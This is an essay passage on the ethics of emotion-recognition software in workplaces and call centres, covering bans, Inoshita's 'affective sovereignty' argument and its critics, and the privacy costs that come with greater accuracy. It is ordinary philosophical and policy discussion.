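A ban protects people who never read a notice, can't judge an error rate or can't safely refuse. The case for a ban is therefore strongest at work. An employee who would lose her job by refusing gains nothing from a right to refuse, and to contest an emotion label she has to challenge her employer. Corren's idea of the consent burden also supports a ban, since a heavy burden on individuals suggests that companies have too much power and the regulator has done too little.

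The scientific argument alone can't justify a permanent ban. If the software's poor accuracy were the only reason for the ban, it should end once the software became accurate. Its supporters need another reason, such as privacy or the employer's power. Those reasons don't apply equally everywhere, and they hardly apply to a woman who buys a watch to track her own moods.

Bans also deny the technology to people who might want it. About a third of the participants in Corvite and colleagues' survey saw no benefit to themselves in emotion inference at work. The rest named at least some benefit, although the survey had first shown participants scenarios in which the technology helped. Five percent thought it might help them get mental health support without having to raise the subject. One, a Black man working full-time, hoped a system could alert his employer when he was "overrun with work and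 burnt out". Some participants also thought software might be fairer than a prejudiced manager.

Managers misread faces too, and a ban on software leaves their guesses in place. But an employee can argue with a manager, who has usually seen more of the situation than the employee's face. A manager's prejudice also affects only one team, whereas a program sold to 500 employers repeats the same error in all of them and leaves a score on file.

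Companies can evade a ban in the same ways as a notice rule, and secret use is equally hard to detect under both. But once someone finds the software, a ban is easier to enforce, because the authority doesn't have to decide whether the notice was clear or the consent freely given.

### Who decides what an emotion means

Disputes about accuracy assume that there is a fact about the person's emotion, which the software either identifies or misses. Inoshita instead asks who has the final say over what an emotion means, and argues in five steps to what Inoshita calls affective sovereignty.

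1. For some recordings, people would disagree about the emotion however many of them listened. Inoshita treats this spread of labels as the recording's meaning.
2. A handful of annotators can't reveal that spread for a single recording.
3. A confident label from the software doesn't show that the disagreement has gone away.
4. If a system can't in principle recover a quantity, nobody should treat its output as the authoritative determination of that quantity. Inoshita calls this the Principle of Interpretive Non-Delegation.
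5. The authority must then lie with somebody else. The person who has the emotion has the best access to its context, her history and her goals, and leaving it to a fallible outside system could distort how she understands herself.

In Inoshita's view, a person can be wrong about her own feelings but keeps the right to correct or reject the machine's interpretation of them. Her authority is procedural, like that of someone who takes responsibility for an interpretation.

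The fourth step moves from what a system can do to what people ought to do, so a critic may suspect that Inoshita invented it to reach the conclusion. Inoshita replies that nobody should use a kitchen scale marked in grams to settle a difference of half a gram, for reasons that have nothing to do with emotions. Another objection is that systems that work for groups are good enough in practice. Inoshita replies that many systems act on individuals, such as a car that changes its sound when it classifies the driver as frustrated. A further worry is that constructed emotion theory also undermines self-knowledge. Inoshita answers that the theory undermines the idea of a perfect inner observer, but that people can still make sense of their own situations.

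Inoshita also denies that the argument makes emotions unreal, since scientists define many real quantities relative to a way of measuring them. Existing proposals for rights over the mind mostly aim to stop outsiders from reading or manipulating it, whereas Inoshita asks who decides after the reading has taken place.

Other difficulties are more serious. The first three steps are about how strangers would label a recording. The caller doesn't know that either, so by the reasoning in the fourth step she shouldn't have any more authority over it than the software does. Her claim to decide rests on the fifth step, which is about what she knows of her own life, and that reason would be just as good without any mathematics about annotators.

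The phrase "in principle" is also too strong. Enough annotators could show fairly well how divided people are about a recording, and Inoshita recommends systems that present the whole spread of judgments. The fourth step would then support only the narrower conclusion that a single label shouldn't be treated as final.

The argument also gives callers the least protection when they may need it most. If everybody mistakes the worried customer for an angry one, the spread is close to zero, and Inoshita allows the system limited authority in such cases. Kim's ethical argument covers this case better. Kim, who introduced affective sovereignty in an earlier paper, holds that people should remain the final interpreters of their emotions even when the predictions are strong. In the newsletter profryankim, Kim asks who has the authority "to make the inference decisive", and lists override, abstention,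 consent, limits on use, and audits as ways to protect the person.

People can have authority over what their emotions mean without controlling how others respond to their behavior. Perhaps a customer who screams at a clerk should have the last word on whether he was frightened or angry, but the clerk may still end the call because of the screaming. Inoshita leaves open how this authority works when several people share the context, as colleagues in an office do. Even so, if customers had the right to reject a label, a bank would have to stop treating "angry" as a fact about a customer who denied it, although it could still note that she had spoken loudly.

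### When the software gets better

Suppose the call centre replaces its software with a version that catches 96 percent of angry callers and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest.

| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Angry callers flagged | 40 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Calm callers wrongly flagged | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30 percent | 72 percent |

Seventy-six fewer callers get a false label, so fewer would face wrong decisions, and fewer would form false beliefs about themselves if they saw the results. The gap between groups would also shrink if the improvement reached everybody.

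But the new software also exposes eight more people who were angry and may have preferred to keep it to themselves. The 40 whom the old software flagged are worse off too. Seven in ten of the old flags were wrong, so the bank had reason to believe a flagged customer who denied being angry. With the new software, it has good reason not to believe the denial. Better software would also be worth using in more places.

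This is why some of Grill and Andalibi's interviewees were more comfortable with inaccurate systems. Corvite and colleagues argue that accuracy could further reduce workers' privacy and make them try harder to hide their feelings. One of their participants feared that an employer would discriminate against her once it knew of her mental health conditions, a harm that would require a correct inference. Another worried that a system might draw her attention to her own feelings at a bad moment.

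If the inference is right, a disclosure of the software's accuracy would be a warning about exposure rather than error. A furious customer who stays polite would learn from "This software is right 72 percent of the time" that his politeness may no longer hide much. A right to contest the label would be of little use to him, since the label is true. He would need a right to refuse the inference or a rule against it.

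How much privacy people lose depends on who receives the reading. An exhausted nurse may benefit when her watch correctly shows that she is under strain. If the hospital gets the same reading, it could lighten her shifts or decide that she isn't fit for promotion, and a more accurate watch wouldn't affect that choice.
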